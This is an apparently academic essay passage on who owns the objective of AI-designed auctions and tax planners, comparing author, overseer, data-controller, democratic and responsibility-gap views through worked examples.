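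Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues more broadly that a language model's outputs get their meaning from people, as a thermometer's readings do. A reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet also argues that a language model cannot commit itself to anything or answer for it, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use it.

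The sceptic's argument is convincing for the linear program, where the machine's "goal" is a formula that a person typed in, but less so when training produces something that nobody asked for. In the video-game experiment, the designers rewarded the coin. If the system's goal were the designers' goal, we would expect the system to go for the coin, but it runs past it. The sceptic can reply that the system is faulty, like the thermometer. That may be the right view of responsibility, but anyone who has to predict or correct the system still needs to know what it is heading for.

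Dennett also held that a goal can be its holder's own even if the holder was designed. In *Postscript, 1994*, he defends his suggestion that people are survival machines for their genes, produced by a design process that did not put their interests first. If a goal always belonged to whatever designed its holder, a couple who decided not to have children would be misusing equipment that belonged to their genes, but most people would say the decision was the couple's own.

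One weakness of comparing a programmer to natural selection is that only the programmer has a plan. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* examines whether Dennett's account is biologically plausible. Even if the account is plausible, it shows only that something designed can have goals of its own, not that an AI tax planner does.

Having a goal would not make the machine the owner of the market's objective. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. An AI manager would hold a digital certificate allowing it to sign contracts and spend the company's money. Arbel and colleagues expect the company's goals to generally come to match those of its AI managers, but the human owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Conversely, a frozen auction has no goal by either Butlin's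 test or Kenton and colleagues', but it may no longer do what its seller wants if its bidders have changed.

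## Author, overseer or the governed as owner of the objective

Owning an objective can mean having chosen it, being able to change or withdraw it, or answering for its results. In a small business, one person usually does all three. A shopkeeper decides to sell off old stock for whatever it will fetch, can stop the sale, and bears the loss if the prices are too low. In a machine-designed market, different people may do these things. If a government adopted the AI Economist's planner, engineers would have chosen its objective, parliament could repeal it, and the finance minister would have to defend the taxes to voters.

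Two cases help to compare the main views of who owns the objective:

- A seller wants to earn as much as possible from her auctions. An engineer trains a network like RegretNet for her, and she approves it after seeing its average revenue and regret. Neither of them can read its rules.
- A finance ministry tells a language model to set "fair" income taxes each year. The ministry gives no formula, and the rates take effect automatically.

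### The author

A solver has no objective until somebody supplies one. In an interview published by the Stone Center (2025), a research centre at the City University of New York, the economist Maximilian Kasy said that algorithms pursue an objective that "someone had to pick". The rules depend on that choice. Myerson's seller, for example, sets a reserve price only because she wants revenue. An author still owns an objective whose consequences she failed to foresee, just as a contract binds a signer who did not foresee what every clause would lead to.

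But the author of a formula often has little idea of what it will select. The arbitrator asked for the couple's greatest total utility and got a rule that burns their painting. Arbel and colleagues point out that people delegate to AI agents because the agents make countless decisions that nobody thinks of, reviews or ratifies. If authors had to foresee a decision to own it, they would own very few.

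Two examples in *Aligned with Whom?*, by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, show that responsibility for an objective depends on more than who wrote it. In both, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarization. In one, this dismays him, because he had set too narrow a goal. In the other, he finds out and changes nothing. The author, the formula and the polarization are the same, yet it seems right to blame Mark more when he changes nothing. He wrote the formula before he knew its effects, so the difference must lie in what he did afterwards with his power to change it.

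### The overseer

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) treats that power as decisive. The paper is purely theoretical and mainly concerns personal assistants, but its definitions apply more widely. A mandate is a record of what a system may do on a principal's behalf, which the principal creates by her own act and can revoke. The goal can come from anywhere, including the system's training or another machine, but the system is autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues that goal. A principal who hands over a goal and keeps no such authority has therefore stopped delegating, even though the goal was once hers.

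On this account, most "autonomous" cars are not autonomous, because the owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Ferreira uses "ownership" more narrowly, to mean legal title to a system or the power to shut it down. If a company runs a system but its customer holds the mandate, the customer can end the system's authority to act for her, and the company can switch it off. The customer is responsible for what the system does under the mandate, and the owner is responsible if the system has no mandate.

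None of this requires the designing system to have a goal of its own. Ferreira counts even a thermostat's setting as a minimal mandate, and calls the thermostat a "delegated system" because it is not quite an agent. A seller can therefore hold authority over a linear program as well as a language model. The account also handles inherited objectives well. A new government that keeps its predecessor's tax formula did not write the formula, but could repeal it and has chosen not to.

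Ferreira also defines a measure of how far a system falls short of its mandate, called agency loss:

L = V(b′) − V(b).

Here b is what the system did, b′ is the best thing the mandate allowed, and V is the value of each under the mandate. In the earlier example of a public body selling an item to one buyer, the revenue-maximizing price yields 0.0625 less than the best intended value. If the mandate records everything the body wants, that shortfall is the loss. If it records only "maximize revenue", the loss at the same price is zero. The measure can therefore detect a system's departure from its mandate, but not an omission from the mandate until the principal corrects the record.

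The hardest problem for this view is that the principal's authority may be only formal. Ferreira accepts that a principal sees only traces of a system's work, such as logs and explanations, and that these may show a step without showing why it seemed appropriate. A principal who cannot tell good rules from bad ones has the power to intervene but cannot know when to use it.

One reply is that the principal needs to understand only the results, just as a patient can dismiss a doctor without knowing any medicine. That is a good reply when bad results show up quickly and there is another doctor, but it is much weaker when the harm takes years to appear or everyone who used to do the job has left. Ferreira classifies agents by whether a mandate is in force, yes or no, but a principal's practical ability to use her authority comes in degrees. Some of the paper's safeguards protect her formal authority,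 for example by letting a system's limits change only with explicit approval, but they do not give her the understanding she needs to decide what to approve.

### Whoever controls the data and computers

Kasy thinks that arguments about whether people or machines are in charge distract from conflicts between people. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) starts from the premise that an AI system maximizes one measurable objective while people want different things, so its decisions almost always create winners and losers. *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (Kasy, 2025) adds that most controversial uses of AI are controversial because of the objective somebody chose, not because the system failed to achieve it. The people who control the necessary data, computing power, expertise and energy choose the objective.

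Giving each person control over her own data would not solve the problem, as Kasy explains in the version published in 2026. Suppose a health insurer wants to learn which visible characteristics predict a disease. It can collect medical records by a method that hides whether any particular person's record was included, so each person loses nothing by sharing hers. Once the insurer has learned the pattern, it can refuse cover to everyone who fits it, including people who shared nothing.

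Auction data works the same way. If a seller trained RegretNet on many real bids, a bidder who withheld hers would barely change the learned prices and would still have to pay them.

Leaving the market may not help her either. Kasy argues that large platforms deliberately prevent their users from connecting with people on rival platforms, although phone companies show that such connections are technically easy to allow. Users then stay because everyone else is there. Individual rationality protects them little, because a worse alternative to taking part lets the designer take more from them, as in Conitzer's divorce example.

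Control of the inputs is a weaker explanation of what a market does. Mark may have had all the data and computing power he needed, yet the result dismayed him. A platform and its advertisers can disagree about the right objective while the auction promotes something neither of them intended, so the conflict between people that Kasy describes can exist alongside a failure of design. Kasy's premise of a single measurable objective also fits RegretNet better than it fits a language model told to do what is "best for society". Kasy could answer that developers train language models to earn high ratings under criteria the developers set, and that the owners' values enter through those criteria.

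Controlling an objective does not give anyone a right to it. Kasy agrees and argues that the people an algorithm affects should have a say in what it maximizes.

### The governed

Korinek and Balwit separate two questions that discussions of AI alignment often treat as one. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals also take account of everyone else it affects. A directly aligned system can be socially misaligned because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. For example, women who never see an advertisement for a well-paid job bear an externality of an advertising auction, however well the auction serves the platform.

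A perfectly altruistic operator could in theory remove the difference by giving everyone's welfare the appropriate weight. But if the altruist is wrong about what society wants, or society changes its mind, the altruist becomes a dictator. Korinek and Balwit see this as a serious risk wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake. The same risk arises when well-meaning researchers choose a welfare function for a tax planner.

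The difficulty for this view is that the governed may have no shared objective to own. Suppose three equally large groups vote on how to divide a tax cut of 100:

| | Renters get | Homeowners get | Farmers get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renters' plan | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Homeowners' plan | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Farmers' plan | 30 | 20 | 50 |

If everyone votes for the plan that gives them the larger share, the homeowners' plan beats the renters' plan by two groups to one, the farmers' plan beats the homeowners' plan, and the renters' plan beats the farmers' plan, so no plan beats both of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few plausible conditions, no method of combining people's rankings avoids such problems unless one person decides everything.

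Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned as long as it does not contradict the judgements people share. All three groups would prefer the renters' plan to one that gave them 45, 25 and 15, so a planner that chose the latter would clearly be misaligned. People also agree, or nearly agree, on many of the choices that matter most, such as saving lives. Where they disagree about the outcome, they may still agree to let operators choose for themselves, as they do when a firm designs a new product.

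Parson (2020), in *Max*, is more hopeful about agreeing on an objective for a whole economy. "Max" is an imaginary AI planner with unlimited computing power. In the version that Parson prefers, people buy and sell as usual, and Max adds a tax or subsidy to each price to correct for things like pollution and monopoly. Max needs a social welfare function, which Parson suggests the public could approximately fix with four numbers:

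- how much extra weight to give people who are worse off
- how much less to count welfare in the future
- how cautious to be about bad outcomes
- how much material consumption matters compared with things like the environment

If future welfare counts for 2% less with each year of delay, welfare 30 years away counts for about 55% as much as welfare today, and at 5% it counts for about 21% as much. In the AI Economist, engineers set the equivalent number mainly to make training work. Parson would leave the choice to a legislature, an election campaign or a jury of randomly chosen citizens. An expert agency might also make it, although in the United States this would face a constitutional challenge over how much power Congress can delegate.

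Parson warns that many technical and opaque steps lie between the four agreed numbers and the prices people pay, and that anyone who could influence those steps even slightly could become enormously rich. The public would therefore also need explanations of Max's decisions and a way to challenge them. Kasy adds that a national vote every four years is too little, and proposes regular panels of randomly selected stakeholders, or a system in which people vote on each issue or delegate their vote to someone they trust. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that such processes do not guarantee good outcomes, but that people cannot have meaningful control of AI without them.

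### Nobody in particular

Sometimes nobody seems to be responsible for a result. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias argued that if nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, it is unfair to blame anyone for it, and society has to ban the machine or live with the gap. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists four kinds of gap: nobody to blame, nobody who can give reasons, no official who answers to the public, and nobody who feels obliged to prevent the harm.

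Such gaps in responsibility are older than AI. Suppose three officials must approve an auction if it earns enough and is truthful enough, and they vote on each condition separately. Anna thinks it meets both conditions. Ben thinks it earns enough but rewards lying, and Carla thinks it is truthful but earns too little. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the auction goes ahead, although Ben and Carla both believe it should not. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, in group decisions of this general kind, a procedure that never leaves a gap and never splits responsibility into fragments must let one person decide for the whole group. Some unclear responsibility may therefore be unavoidable when people decide together.

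Arbel and colleagues argue that holding human principals to account will not be enough. A principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful one cannot watch an AI agent's every decision without losing the benefit of having the agent. They compare holding only principals to account to punishing only Wal-Mart when one of its employees commits a murder. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the murder by not committing it, so the law needs to give him a reason to refrain. They want the law to be able to sanction AI agents too, for example by taking resources that the agents need for their goals.

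A fine works only on a system that responds to the loss. A frozen auction network would set the same prices after a fine as before. The Wal-Mart comparison is more convincing for a long-running agent that holds money and plans ahead than for most of the market-designing systems researchers have tested.

The idea of a gap also faces a more general objection. Those who make it, whom *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls "deflationists", hold that existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. The law can decide in advance who pays for a harm, whether or not that person could have foreseen it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise suggests holding to account either the AI itself or someone connected with it, such as its owner. Such a rule settles who compensates the victims, but whoever pays may have had no part in choosing the objective.

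### The seller and the ministry

| View | Owner of the seller's objective | Owner of the ministry's objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The author owns it | The seller, with her engineer as author of the penalty on regret | The ministry, but only for the word "fair" |
| The overseer owns it | The seller, if she can withdraw the auction | The ministry, if it can still set taxes without the model |
| Control of data and computing decides | The seller, or a platform if it holds the bidders' data | Partly the model's developer |
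| The governed have a claim | The seller, within limits that protect bidders and others | Taxpayers |
| Sometimes nobody fully owns it | Mostly the seller, with a gap over what bidders lose | Possibly nobody |

All five views give the seller a better claim than the ministry. "Revenue" has a plain meaning, she can see each month how much she has earned, and bidders who dislike her auction can usually go elsewhere. It remains unclear who decided how much bidders could gain by lying. The penalty schedule used in training partly determines that amount. The engineer might have chosen the schedule because training ran smoothly with it, and the seller might have approved the result because revenue was high. A bidder who lost money by being honest could complain to both, and each could truthfully say they had never decided to penalize honesty. The law could still reasonably hold the seller responsible,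 since she approved the auction and kept the money.

The ministry's instruction settles much less. Suppose one tax schedule would leave a poor, a middle-income and a rich household with 20, 40 and 120, and a steeper one would leave them with 30, 45 and 75. The steeper schedule is better for two of the three households but lowers the total from 180 to 150. Either could be called fair. The ministry could not avoid the choice by asking for the highest average income, because, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out, an unweighted average already implies a position on how to distribute value. If the model picks the steeper schedule, it has decided a question that parties contest in elections, and its choice depends partly on how its developer trained it.

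Retaining authority over the model does not fully justify the ministry's delegation. Ferreira requires that authority never grow as it passes down a chain of delegation. If parliament authorized the ministry to administer taxes but not to decide what is fair, the ministry could not give the model the power to decide what is fair, even though it can switch the model off.

### Facts that change the answer

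Readable rules help the seller a great deal. If her engineer used a learned affine maximizer instead, she could read its short list of allocations and see what she was approving. She would then be closer to an author of the rules themselves and would know better when to withdraw them.

The ministry's tax schedule is already readable because it is only a few numbers, but nobody can read the idea of fairness that produced it. Defining that idea in writing would help more than simplifying the schedule. So would requiring ministers to adopt the rates each year before they take effect, because a minister who compares two schedules and signs one has chosen it, even if a model drafted both.

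The power to revoke matters most when the objective starts to go wrong. If the seller had signed a five-year contract that let only the vendor change the auction, she would still have chosen revenue as the goal but could no longer correct how the auction raised it. The ministry could lose its power without signing anything if its tax economists left and nobody replaced them. It would still have the legal right to dismiss the model but would have nobody to do the model's work.

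Consent matters most for the people under the rules. Bidders who choose this auction over others have accepted that the seller wants their money, and have little claim to set her objective. Their claim is stronger if hers is the only platform where they can trade. Individual taxpayers cannot opt out, so their consent has to come through politics. A parliament that debated and fixed something like Parson's four numbers would give taxpayers a real share in the objective. A vote for "fair taxes" would not, because supporters of either schedule could vote for it.
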